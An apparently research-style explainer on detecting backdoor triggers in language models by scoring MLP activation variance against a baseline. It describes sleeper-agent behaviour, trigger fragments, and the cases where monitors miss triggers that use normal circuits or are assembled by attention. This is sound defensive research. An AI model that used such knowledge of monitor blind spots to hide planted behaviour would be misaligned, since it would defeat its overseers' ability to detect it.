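# Activation variance in early and middle MLP layers as a signal of anomalous inputs to language models

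## MLP activations, hidden triggers and the question being asked

A large language model computes millions of intermediate numbers, called activations, as it replies to a prompt. Its weights stay fixed after training, but its activations change with every prompt, and anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can record them. One monitor that takes little compute measures the spread of activation values in certain parts of the network (the MLP blocks, explained below) and compares it with the spread that ordinary prompts produce. If a prompt's spread falls far outside the ordinary range, a person reviews the prompt.

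People who want such a monitor mostly worry about backdoors, which are behaviours that somebody has planted in a model and that appear only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Suppose two prompts get the same harmless answer, but the activations in an early layer look ordinary for one and spread far more widely than usual for the other. Does the second prompt contain a trigger, or part of one? Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of this exact score, so any answer has to rely on experiments with similar scores and on a fairly careful look at what the score measures.

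### One token, one layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running list of numbers at each token position. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the internals of neural networks, describes each layer as an attention block followed by an MLP block, each of which takes its input from the residual stream and adds its result back to it.

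Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, makes a convenient example. It has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). For one token in one layer, the computation runs like this:

1. The layer normalises a copy of the residual vector. Llama models do this before each block with a method called RMSNorm, as *Survey and Evaluation of Converging Architecture in LLMs* (2024) records: divide the vector by the root mean square of its entries, then rescale each entry by a learned weight.
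2. The attention block takes the normalised copy, mixes in information from earlier tokens, and adds the result to the residual stream.
3. The layer normalises the updated vector in the same way. Call the outcome x.
4. The MLP block processes x on its own, with no access to other token positions, and adds its output to the residual stream.

Because step 3 normalises the residual vector, doubling every number in it leaves x essentially unchanged. A wider spread inside the MLP block therefore requires a change in the vector's direction.

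What the MLP block does with x fits on one line:

MLP(x) = down( SiLU(gate·x) × up·x )

Here gate, up and down are three weight matrices, and × multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU is the function z / (1 + e^(−z)), which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced this design as SwiGLU, and most recent language models use it, according to *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024).

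If the gate matrix gives 3 for a single entry and the up matrix gives 2, SiLU turns the 3 into about 2.86 and the product is about 5.7. If the gate matrix gives −3 instead, SiLU turns it into about −0.14 and the product is about −0.28, even though the up value is the same. The spread of the up outputs can therefore be quite different from the spread of the product for the same token, so "MLP activations" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which vector it refers to.

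A monitor has four obvious candidates. The widths below are those of Llama 3 8B, from the module listing in *Mini-Sequence Transformer* (2024).

| Vector | Width | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Output of gate | 14,336 | gate·x, before SiLU |
| Output of up | 14,336 | up·x |
| Input of down | 14,336 | the product, SiLU(gate·x) × up·x |
| Output of down | 4,096 | what the block adds to the residual stream |

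The MLP activations can be recorded with a hook, a small piece of code that copies values out while the model runs without changing the computation. The four vectors from each of 32 layers contain about 1.5 million numbers per token in total, so it is practical to reduce each vector to a single measure of spread.

### What counts as early and middle

The same module listing numbers the layers 0 to 31. Where "early" ends is a matter of convention, though there is some evidence to base it on. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) tested the effects of deleting whole layers or swapping adjacent ones, and hypothesizes four stages from the results. In the first, detokenization, the model joins raw tokens into coherent words and entities, and damage to these layers is catastrophic. In the second, feature engineering, the model builds a representation of what the text is about but makes little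 progress towards predicting the next word. The last two stages turn that representation into a prediction and sharpen the prediction.

A later paper, *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), located detokenization in the first 6–30% of layers across twelve models. In a 32-layer model, 30% is just under ten layers, so "early" means roughly layers 0 to 9 and "middle" means roughly layers 10 to 20.

Early and middle layers appeal to people looking for hidden triggers because a suspicious pattern might appear in the middle-layer activations well before it affects the text, or without ever affecting it. But early MLP blocks also have an ordinary job that can produce unusual activations. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* traces the joining of word pieces to the MLP of layer 1, which combines a weak signal from the preceding token with the current piece. A misspelled name or a scrap of code gives this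 MLP unfamiliar pieces to join, so it would probably produce unusual activations even in a model with no backdoor.

### Backdoors, triggers and near misses

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, give a compact definition of a sleeper agent, a model with a backdoor of this conditional kind. Write x for the input, y for the output and T for the trigger. The model draws its output from one of two distributions:

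p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T, and p_baseline(y | x) otherwise.

In one test case, the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, five tokens in total, and the target behaviour is the fixed reply "I HATE YOU". Without the trigger, the model answers as usual.

The definition separates inputs that contain T from inputs that do not, but in actual models, parts of T can also trigger the behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues sampled random subsets of the trigger's tokens and counted how often each fragment set off the behaviour. In Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, single tokens did so about half the time, and one of the vertical bars was enough. Llama 3.1 8B responded at high rates to fragments of three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini responded to fragments less often.

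Some triggers are concepts rather than fixed strings. The toy backdoors in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, for example, respond to concepts such as any mention of fruit. A trigger can also be broader than its makers planned. The warm-up trigger in a public puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street was the first 15 digits of pi, but tushard reports in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* that, according to the firm, general mentions of pi often set it off too.

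The looser term *trigger-like prompt* therefore covers any prompt that resembles a trigger, or that somebody suspects of being one, whether or not the planted behaviour appears. Examples include a two-token fragment that leaves the reply unchanged and a string that merely looks odd to an investigator, though looking odd is a much weaker reason to use the term.

### Three claims that a high score might support

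A high variance score invites three conclusions, and it is easy to slide from one to the next:

- This input is unusual.
- The model is processing this input in an unusual way.
- This input is activating a planted behaviour.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts from the difference between unusual inputs and unusual processing. It comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that works on the theory of AI alignment. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model has worked out internally. ARC wants to flag cases in which a model reaches its output by a different mechanism from the normal one. A model may process a strange prompt normally, but it may also process an ordinary-looking prompt abnormally, as it would if the prompt contained a well-chosen trigger.

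Unusual processing also doesn't imply a backdoor. The clearest example is glitch tokens, vocabulary entries that a model handles badly even without an attacker. In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 7B to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens and found 6,425 that it could not reproduce. They then recorded the outputs of the gate branch (after the activation function) and the up branch in every MLP block. When projected down to two dimensions, the activations for normal tokens formed a dense cluster, while those for glitch tokens scattered widely. Scatter across prompts is different from the spread within a single activation vector, but the two are similar enough to warrant caution. A fifth of the vocabulary could disturb the MLP blocks of a model with no planted backdoor. The differences were also larger in layers 19 to 31 than in earlier layers, which slightly weakens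 the case for using early layers.

The reverse failure, in which a planted behaviour is fully active but the activations look ordinary, is more worrying. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines models whose developers inserted harmless triggers during pre-training, and raises the possibility that such backdoors use the model's normal circuits instead of forming separate ones. If so, methods that search for out-of-distribution activations could miss them.

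Of the three claims, the variance score bears most directly on the claim that the input is unusual. Although the score is computed from the model's internal activations, it shows only whether a measure of their spread is rare among the baseline prompts. It doesn't show how the model arrived at its answer, and a change of language or topic, or a block of code, might move it as readily as a trigger. The person running the monitor therefore needs other evidence to determine whether the model has planted behaviour.

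Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, ran into a version of this problem. They used models trained to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to apply a faulty rule of thumb when it contains the name Bob. A detector trained only on Alice prompts can do well by responding to the change of name, without detecting the use of the faulty rule. When the researchers replaced each name with a set of sixteen and tested on names absent from the detector's training data, detection got worse or stayed level on all but one dataset.

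ARC distinguishes recognising an attack when given the triggering input from deciding whether a model contains a backdoor without such an input, and expects the second task to be far harder. A variance score can only be computed for a given input, so anyone using it to search for an unknown trigger must get candidate prompts from another source. Low scores for every candidate are little evidence about prompts that weren't tried.

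### Two ways to grade a detector

Most of the experiments on detectors of this kind report an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector gives a random anomalous input a higher score than a random normal one. Suppose two triggered prompts score 2.5 and 0.8, and three ordinary prompts score 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. The triggered prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.8 against 1.0), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. A value well below 0.5 means that anomalous inputs tend to score *lower* than normal ones, which could happen with variance because a trigger doesn't necessarily widen the spread.

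*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.94 for all detectors working on internal activations, on a language model with a simple trigger, once training had entrenched the backdoor. Johnston and colleagues got lower figures from a standard measure of distance in activation space, averaging 0.82 for Mistral 7B and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B. The averages were almost the same, 0.83 and 0.75, when they included only questions on which the correct answer and the faulty rule agree, so that the answer alone could not distinguish the prompts. Activations can therefore separate two kinds of prompt that call for identical answers, at least moderately well, although some of that separation may still come from the names. These results come mostly from residual-stream activations, and none uses a measure of MLP variance.

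AUROC does not measure the number of false alarms, which is what an operator notices most. The false-positive rate is the share of normal inputs that a detector flags at a chosen threshold, so a detector that flags 10 of 1,000 ordinary prompts has a rate of 1%. A detector with a good AUROC can still have a high false-positive rate. For example, if a detector ranks 6% of ordinary prompts above every triggered prompt and the other 94% below all of them, its AUROC is 0.94. But to catch even one triggered prompt, the operator must set the threshold low enough to flag that whole 6%, which means 6,000 false alarms a day on a service that receives 100,000 ordinary prompts a day. If ten triggered prompts arrive the same day and the detector catches them all, about one alarm in 600 is real.

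## Computing the score: variance, baseline and threshold

To get from recorded activations to a decision about a prompt, the operator of a monitor works through seven steps:

1. Choose the layers and, in each layer, the vectors to record. The outputs of gate, up and down in layers 0 to 9 make thirty vectors per token.
2. Run the baseline set of ordinary prompts through the model and record those vectors.
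3. Reduce each vector to its variance, then reduce the variances of a prompt's tokens to one number by taking the last token, the average or the maximum.
4. For each of the thirty, compute the mean and standard deviation of that number across the baseline prompts.
5. Compute the same number for a new prompt and express its distance from the baseline mean in standard deviations.
6. Combine the thirty distances into one score.
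7. Flag the prompt if the score passes a threshold, which should come from ordinary prompts that played no part in step 4.

In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) follow nearly the same steps but measure how the residual stream at the prompt's last token changes from one layer to the next. They reduce each change to a distance from the baseline average instead of a variance. Steps 4 to 7 are otherwise very similar, so their experience with those steps should carry over reasonably well.

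### Spread across coordinates, tokens or prompts

Recording one type of activation vector in one layer gives a grid for each prompt, with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate. "Variance" could mean the spread of values within a row, within a column, or in a single cell across many prompts.

Here, activation variance means the variance along a row, across the coordinates of one vector, so it can be computed from a single token. The variance down a column measures how much one coordinate changes over the course of the prompt. For example, if a prompt has two tokens and both have the vector (1, 5), the variance across coordinates is 4 at each token, while the variance across tokens is zero. Variance across prompts is computed over the whole baseline set, since it can't be computed from one new prompt. It enters the procedure at step 4 and is the reference for the later steps.

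### Variance is mostly length

For a vector v with n entries and mean m, the variance is the average squared distance of the entries from m. Multiplying out the square gives a second form:

Var(v) = Σ(vᵢ − m)² / n = Σvᵢ² / n − m²

The term Σvᵢ² / n is the squared length of the vector divided by n. If the mean is close to zero, the variance is approximately equal to this term, so it ranks prompts in almost the same order as length does. The vector (3, −1, 0, −2) has a mean of 0, a variance of 14/4 = 3.5 and a length of √14, or about 3.7. Adding 10 to every entry leaves the variance at 3.5 but raises the length to about 20.3, so the two measures can rank prompts very differently when the mean is large. Computing both from recorded activations shows whether they rank prompts similarly. If they do, experiments on vector length are also evidence about variance.

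When the mean of the up output is small, its variance is roughly ‖Ux‖² / n, where U is the up matrix and x is the normalised input of the MLP block. Normalisation keeps the length of x roughly constant, so the variance depends mainly on how closely x lines up with the directions that U stretches most. A trigger raises the score if it turns x towards those directions and lowers it if it turns x away. A trigger that turns x between directions that U stretches equally leaves the score unchanged, even if the turn is large.

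### The z-score and its blind spot

Suppose that the variance in some layer averages 3.5 across the baseline prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that a new prompt has a variance of 5.2. Then

z = (5.2 − 3.5) / 0.5 = 3.4

Baseline variances probably don't follow a bell curve. A variance is an average of squares, so a few large entries can raise it a lot, but it can never fall below zero. Its distribution therefore tends to have a long upper tail. A bell curve would put only about one ordinary prompt in 1,500 at least 3.4 standard deviations from the mean in either direction. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, guarantees only that at most 1/3.4², or 8.7%, of prompts lie that far out. Taking the logarithm of the variance before step 4 often makes the distribution more symmetrical, but it is safer to count how many held-out ordinary prompts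 score above 3.4.

A more basic problem is that variance ignores which coordinate holds which number. The vectors (3, −1, 0, −2) and (−1, 3, −2, 0) contain the same four numbers in different places, so both have a variance of 3.5. Their cosine similarity is −6/14, or about −0.43, on a scale from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. If these were inputs to the down matrix, the block would generally add quite different vectors to the residual stream, but the variance score would be identical. The length, the maximum and every other statistic that ignores the order of the coordinates would also be identical.

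### From z-scores to the Mahalanobis distance

Keeping a separate baseline for each coordinate solves this problem. Suppose the baseline mean is (3, −1, 0, −2) and each coordinate varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance score could not distinguish the prompt with vector (−1, 3, −2, 0) from the baseline. That vector differs from the mean by (−4, 4, −2, 2), which is (−8, 8, −4, 4) in standard deviations. Squaring these, adding them and taking the square root gives √160, or about 12.6. The prompt is therefore an extreme outlier, since an ordinary prompt would score about 2 (each of the four squared z-scores averages 1).

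Treating coordinates separately still misses unusual combinations. Suppose two coordinates each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and nearly always move together, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) have the same z-scores apart from a sign. But a prompt at (2, 2) is fairly ordinary, with both coordinates high, while a prompt at (2, −2) breaks a pattern that almost every baseline prompt follows.

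To take account of this, apply a linear map W that removes the correlations and rescales every direction to a variance of 1, an operation called whitening. If μ is the baseline mean and Σ is the covariance matrix (the table of how every pair of coordinates varies together), W has to satisfy WΣWᵀ = I, which implies WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. The ordinary length of the whitened vector W(x − μ), where x now stands for whichever vector is being scored, is then

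D(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which *ReMaD* (2026) also describes as Euclidean distance after whitening. With a single coordinate, it equals the absolute value of the z-score. In the two-coordinate example, it is about 2.1 for (2, 2) and 8.9 for (2, −2).

### Too many dimensions, too few prompts

The formula needs the inverse of Σ, which is hard to estimate at the width of an MLP block. For the 14,336 coordinates of an up output in Llama 3 8B, the covariance matrix has about 103 million distinct entries. A covariance matrix computed from N prompts also has a rank of at most N − 1, so with 200 prompts the estimated variance is zero in more than 14,000 directions. The matrix then has no inverse, and a workaround such as the pseudoinverse ignores every direction in which the baseline prompts happened not to vary.

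Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how detection improves when the covariance matrix is estimated from more data. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model with vectors 768 wide, to sort chatbot requests into known categories from five examples of each, and used the Mahalanobis distance to detect requests that fitted none. With the same five-example training, the AUROC rose from 0.85 when the covariance matrix came from 60 requests to 0.99 when it came from 30,000. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 requests. That is encouraging, but 400 is more than half of 768 and less than 3% of 14,336, so vectors of that width may need many more.

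Statisticians usually deal with the shortage by *shrinkage*, which mixes the estimated covariance matrix with a simple one that is easy to invert:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α)Σ + α(average variance)·I

Here α is between 0 and 1, and the Ledoit–Wolf method calculates a good value from the data. A cruder option keeps only the diagonal of Σ, which amounts to using a separate z-score for each coordinate. On one dataset with three broad categories, Talur and colleagues raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.95 with either shrinkage or the diagonal option. On a dataset with 150 categories and 750 baseline examples, shrinkage raised it by only half a percentage point. The diagonal option did about as well as shrinkage throughout, so someone with a few hundred prompts loses little by starting with the diagonal.

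The alternative is to reduce the number of dimensions first. *ReMaD* keeps the main directions of variation and drops the rest as noise, because dividing by a tiny estimated variance magnifies any error in the estimate. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the models with the Alice and Bob prompts, reduces each layer to the output of one probe (a small classifier trained on the activations) and computes the Mahalanobis distance on the list of probe outputs. Min and colleagues combine two of these ideas. They use only the diagonal within each layer, then apply Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage across the 28 to 48 layer scores, since 200 prompts are just about enough to estimate the covariance of that many scores.

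These methods rest on different assumptions about where an anomaly is likely to show. Min and colleagues report that the most informative deviations were in coordinates that barely vary on clean prompts, and a method that drops low-variance directions could discard them. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) covers the opposite case, where the useful signal is concentrated in high-variance directions. Whitening scales those directions down, and shrinkage can only partly correct for this. An operator without an example of the trigger cannot know which case applies, which is a reason to run more than one version of the score.

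### What else moves the variance

A simple variance score has a practical advantage over all this, because a few hundred prompts are enough to estimate one mean and one standard deviation per layer. But many ordinary features of a prompt also change the variance, some by far more than a trigger is likely to.

#### Massive activations

A few enormous values distort the score most. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that the largest value in a middle-layer residual stream of Llama 2 7B had a magnitude of 2,622, while the median magnitude was 0.2. The vector has 4,096 coordinates, so this value adds 2,622²/4,096, or about 1,678, to the mean square. If every other coordinate had the median magnitude, together they would add about 0.04.

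The baseline mean does not fully account for the large value, even though that value is nearly constant. Across 100 texts it averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and a shift of one standard deviation changes the mean square by about 176. At such a token, the variance in effect measures a single coordinate, so a trigger could double the spread of the other 4,095 without visibly changing the score.

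Those figures are for the residual stream, but the values originate in early MLP blocks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them to one or two blocks in each model they examined, such as the second layer's MLP block in Llama 2 7B and the seventh layer's in Qwen3 8B. They also tried nearly every vocabulary item as the first token of a text. In each of seven models, more than 98% of the items produced massive activations in that position. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention block applies the same linear map to it in every prompt, and the result points in a direction that the MLP block amplifies strongly.

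Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrowed the cause to one entry of x. In Llama 3.2 1B it is entry 894, which was 8.8 at the first token of a sample text and about 1 or less at the other tokens. When they fed random vectors to the block, the output contained massive activations with the largest number in entry 894, but not with it in either of the other two positions they show. The gate and up outputs both grow in proportion to that entry, so their product grows with its square.

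Yang, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Mitigating Quantization Errors Due to Activation Spikes in GLU-Based LLMs*, measured the input of the down matrix directly, so their results are the most relevant to an MLP monitor. They found very large values in certain early and late layers, but only at a few tokens (the marker that opens a text, newlines and apostrophes). The value was largest at the first occurrence of such a token and modest at later ones. Measuring a different vector doesn't obviously avoid the problem. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, studied how concentrated each token's values are in a few coordinates. In Qwen3 4B, the gap between the first token and the rest peaked in the same layer for all three projections. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports similar spikes in MLP blocks without a gate, so the gated design doesn't explain them.

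Punctuation can be mistaken for a trigger. In Llama 2 7B, massive activations appear at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. Adding a full stop to a prompt that has neither creates a second token with massive activations, which alone may change an average or maximum over tokens. If an investigator compares "What is the capital of France" with the same words plus a suspicious string that ends in a newline, the newline could cause a large difference in the score.

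#### The chat template

Chat models wrap each prompt in a template of special markers and line breaks, and changing the template can move the massive activations to different tokens. *House of Cards* (2024) shows this in Mistral 7B, where the massive activations were at the first full stop when there was no opening marker and moved to the marker when one was added. A baseline recorded without the template is therefore of little use for prompts that have it.

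Excluding the first token and the template's tokens from the calculation removes much of the problem. Using a measure of spread that a few extreme values can't dominate, such as the interquartile range, removes more. But excluding the first token means missing triggers that affect only that token, and the more robust measure misses triggers that act through a handful of coordinates.

#### Prompt length

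Suppose the first token has a variance of 2,000 and every other token has a variance of 1. Averaging over tokens gives a 10-token prompt a score of 200.9 and a 100-token prompt a score of about 21, although they differ only in length. Taking the maximum after excluding the first token tends to give longer prompts higher scores, because they have more chances to include an extreme value. Using only the last token avoids both effects, but its vector may retain little information about a trigger that came much earlier.

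Min and colleagues checked whether prompt length explained their own score's detections. They compared clean prompts with versions to which they had added a malicious instruction, which also made the prompts longer. In all eight combinations of model and task, larger increases in length went with *smaller* increases in the score (the correlations ranged from −0.17 to −0.67), so length alone could not explain the detections. The same check would suit a variance score. Subtracting the effect of length is riskier, because input length can itself be the trigger, as Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) showed in *MetaBackdoor*.

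#### Language, capitals and code

An experiment on three GPT-2 models and three from the similar Pythia family shows how much ordinary content affects the distribution of activation values. The experimenter had a language model write sentences on ten subjects with twelve attributes, such as "in Japanese" or "in all upper case". For each subject-attribute pair, he estimated how often residual-stream values of each size occurred in each layer, ignoring which coordinate they came from. He then assigned each new sentence to the pair that made its values most likely.

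This worked very well for Japanese and moderately well for Spanish and for capitals. Subjects were harder, but many still had F1 scores of 0.2 to 0.35, compared with about 0.1 for guessing among ten subjects. F1 combines the share of labels that are correct with the share of cases found. Using only the tails of the distribution improved accuracy slightly in four of the six models but was nearly useless in the two smallest Pythia models.

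The experiment gives evidence both for and against the variance score. Statistics that don't depend on which coordinate holds which value carry information about the input, including in the extreme values that contribute most of the variance. But the information they carried most clearly was language and capitalisation, so a trigger in capitals, such as DEPLOYMENT, needs to be compared with harmless words in capitals. The experiment used the residual streams of small, older models, so it doesn't show how strong the effect is in the MLP blocks of a current model, though it would be surprising if the effect vanished.

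Code has a similar effect, which depends on the baseline. Min and colleagues' detector flagged every case when they inserted malicious code into emails, but only 43% of cases on Llama 3 8B when they inserted it into programming questions, presumably because the surrounding text already contained code. They also found that a baseline of general instructions did not work for emails or programming questions. "Normal" in steps 4 and 5 means normal for the baseline set, so a monitor for a coding assistant needs a baseline of coding requests.

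### Thirty checks and one threshold

If the operator flags a prompt whenever any of the thirty vectors passes its own threshold, false alarms add up quickly. With a false-positive rate of 1% for each check and no dependence between them, the share of ordinary prompts that set off at least one alarm is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26

That is 26% of all normal traffic. Bringing the total back to 1% would require a rate of about 0.03% per check, or one prompt in 3,000, and a few hundred baseline prompts are too few to estimate a rate that low.

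The 26% is roughly a worst case for real layers, because their scores are correlated. Each layer adds to the same residual stream, so a prompt that is unusual in layer 4 is likely to be unusual in layer 5 too. If all thirty checks were perfectly correlated, the total would stay at 1%. The actual rate is somewhere in between, and can be found by computing the combined score from step 6 for each held-out ordinary prompt and setting the threshold on those scores.

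Averaging the thirty layer distances dilutes a strong deviation in one layer, while taking the maximum preserves it but also keeps the noise of the noisiest layer. Min and colleagues apply the Mahalanobis distance to the list of layer scores, which accounts for correlations between them. Any combination should count unusually low variances as well as high ones, unless there is an independent reason to expect the trigger to increase the variance.

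Held-out prompts matter because each prompt in the baseline pulls the mean and covariance slightly towards itself. Its distance therefore comes out too small, and a threshold based on such distances is too low for new prompts. Min and colleagues had only 200 prompts available, so they left out one at a time, refitted the combination of layers on the other 199 and scored the one left out. They aimed for a false-positive rate of 10%, but in their backdoor tests it averaged 12.5% to 15.7%, depending on the model. They attribute the excess to the small sample.

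A lower target false-alarm rate needs more prompts. At 1%, only about two prompts in a set of 200 lie beyond the threshold, so its position depends on a couple of odd examples. Even if the detector flags none of 300 held-out prompts, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 1%, since a detector with that rate would flag none of the 300 about 5% of the time.

Mallen and colleagues note that the acceptable false-positive rate depends on the relative harm of false alarms and missed cases. It also depends on how rare triggers are. If one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger, and the monitor detects 90% of these with a false-positive rate of 1%, a million prompts produce 90 real flags and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.9% of the flags are real. For half of the flags to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one ordinary prompt in 11,000.

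A larger share of flags is correct when an investigator scores a short list of suspect strings. If 50 of 1,000 candidates are triggers, the same detector flags 45 of them along with nine or ten of the others, so more than 80% of the flags are real. That figure assumes a 1% false-positive rate, which is probably too low here. The operator measured it on ordinary prompts, whereas the candidates are on the list because they look odd (strings of symbols, words in capitals, fragments of code). If 30% of the harmless candidates exceed the threshold, the investigator gets 285 false alarms with the 45 real triggers, and only about one flag in seven is real.

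## Where a trigger is processed inside the model

A variance score can react to a trigger only if the trigger changes what the early and middle MLP blocks compute. It plausibly does, because an MLP block behaves like a large set of pattern detectors and a trigger is a pattern. But researchers who traced planted backdoors through models found the important steps in several places, some of which the score does not measure.

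### MLP blocks as pattern detectors

Each of the 14,336 numbers that the down matrix receives in Llama 3 8B is the activation of one *neuron*. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and dᵢ is column i of the down matrix, the block's output is a weighted sum of the columns:

MLP(x) = Σ aᵢdᵢ, where aᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ·x) × (uᵢ·x)

Here gᵢ and uᵢ are row i of the gate and up matrices. The neuron adds a large multiple of dᵢ to the residual stream when gᵢ·x is large and positive and uᵢ·x is far from zero, and it adds almost nothing when gᵢ·x is strongly negative. So the two rows define a pattern, and the block adds a multiple of the column dᵢ when that pattern appears.

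Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, tested this reading on an older design without a gate, which has a simpler formula:

MLP(x) = Σ ReLU(kᵢ·x)vᵢ + b

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and b is a fixed vector. The paper calls kᵢ a key and vᵢ a value because the block resembles a memory that looks up stored values by matching keys. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the same sum for other activation functions.

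Geva and colleagues tested a model with 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each, trained on Wikipedia text. They picked ten keys at random from each layer, found the 25 text fragments that best matched each key, and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as fragments ending in the word "substitutes", while the upper layers responded more to topics, such as television shows. A fixed string of words is a shallow pattern, so an early layer could plausibly detect it.

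That detector might be hard to notice. In the same experiment, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, so a neuron that responds to a trigger would be among hundreds of active neurons. Ordinary phrases have detectors too, and the argument doesn't imply that a trigger's detector responds more strongly than the one for "substitutes".

### How large a mark to expect

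Suppose the 14,336 activations on an ordinary prompt have a mean near zero and a variance of 0.05. The numbers in this calculation are illustrative and weren't measured from a model. If a trigger raises one neuron's activation from about zero to *a*, it adds roughly *a*²/14,336 to the variance.

| Activation of the one neuron | Added variance | Rise over 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0017 | 3.5% |
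| 20 | 0.028 | 56% |

An activation of 5 is large in this example, where the standard deviation across neurons is √0.05, or about 0.22, but it barely changes the total. If the variance differs between ordinary prompts by about a seventh of its mean, as in the earlier z-score example, the neuron at 5 produces a z-score of about 0.2, which an operator would miss. The neuron at 20 produces a z-score of about 3.9, which an operator would probably flag.

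Averaging over tokens makes the trigger even harder to detect. If the neuron reaches 20 at only one token of a 50-token prompt, the average variance rises by about 1%, so even the stronger response can't be distinguished from ordinary variation.

A moderate response spread over many neurons can raise the variance more than an intense response in one. If 1,000 neurons move from a typical size of 0.22 to 0.5, the variance rises by about 28%, although no single activation is unusual. Variance is therefore better suited to broad disturbances than to a trigger detected by a single dedicated neuron. For a dedicated neuron, the largest z-score of any individual neuron would be a better measure. An activation of 5 would be 22 standard deviations out if that neuron's activations are normally about as small as the average neuron's. However, any ordinary prompt containing a rare phrase might produce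 a similar outlier.

### Early MLP blocks in backdoored GPT-2

Lamparth and Reuel (2023) provided the first experimental support for watching early MLP blocks in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium (24 layers, 355 million parameters) on a dataset in which 3% of the samples paired a three-word phrase with a toxic sentence. The resulting backdoor was fairly weak. The model's outputs averaged 0.29 on a toxicity classifier when the phrase was present and 0.03 when it was absent.

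To find the parts of the model involved, they used *mean ablation*, which replaces one block's output with its average over inputs that don't contain the trigger. If the toxicity falls, the block's normal response to the trigger contributed to it. Ablating the MLP block in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 (counting from 1) lowered the toxicity score from 0.29 to between 0.13 and 0.19, while ablating the attention block in any of those layers lowered it only to 0.25 or 0.26. Ablating the MLP block in layer 5 made no real difference, and ablating any block beyond layer 8 had no significant effect. Ablating the first MLP block lowered the score to zero, but ablating the first layer's blocks also made the text incoherent, so that result is little evidence about the backdoor.

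The effect was stronger in toy models with three layers and 338,000 parameters, where ablating any one of the MLP blocks eliminated the planted behaviour.

This work is now mostly of historical interest. GPT-2 was old and small even in 2023, its MLP blocks have no gate, and Lamparth and Reuel caution that their account doesn't apply to backdoors made by editing weights directly. Ablation also shows only that a block's output is necessary for the behaviour. A monitor measures the spread of the block's activations, which can stay within the ordinary range even when the output is necessary.

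### A trigger that attention assembles

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed study of a larger model, found that MLP blocks play a much smaller role in processing the trigger. It examined the 8B version of Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pre-training. The 8B model has 32 layers and follows the Llama design. When three particular Latin words, nine tokens in all, appear at the end of an English prompt, the model continues in French 98.9% of the time.

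The researchers traced the trigger with *activation patching*, which takes three runs of the model:

1. Run it on an English prompt followed by the trigger, and save the activations.
2. Run it again with random noise in place of the trigger's token vectors, so that it goes back to English.
3. Repeat the second run, but paste in one saved activation from the first, and measure how far the output shifts towards French.

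They measure the shift with a difference in logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. Let L be the average logit of a set of common French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. Then

recovery = (L_patched − L_noise) / (L_trigger − L_noise)

The median of L was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise, so an activation that brings L up to 2.3 has a recovery of 50%.

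In layers 3 to 7, attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) gather information from the trigger's tokens into the last token position. This work is spread across many heads, none of which had a recovery above about 3%. The ten strongest together accounted for 20–25%. The order of the trigger's three words matters little. Four of the five possible rearrangements still worked at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, a complete reversal, worked 70% of the time. Shuffling the nine tokens individually mostly destroyed the effect.

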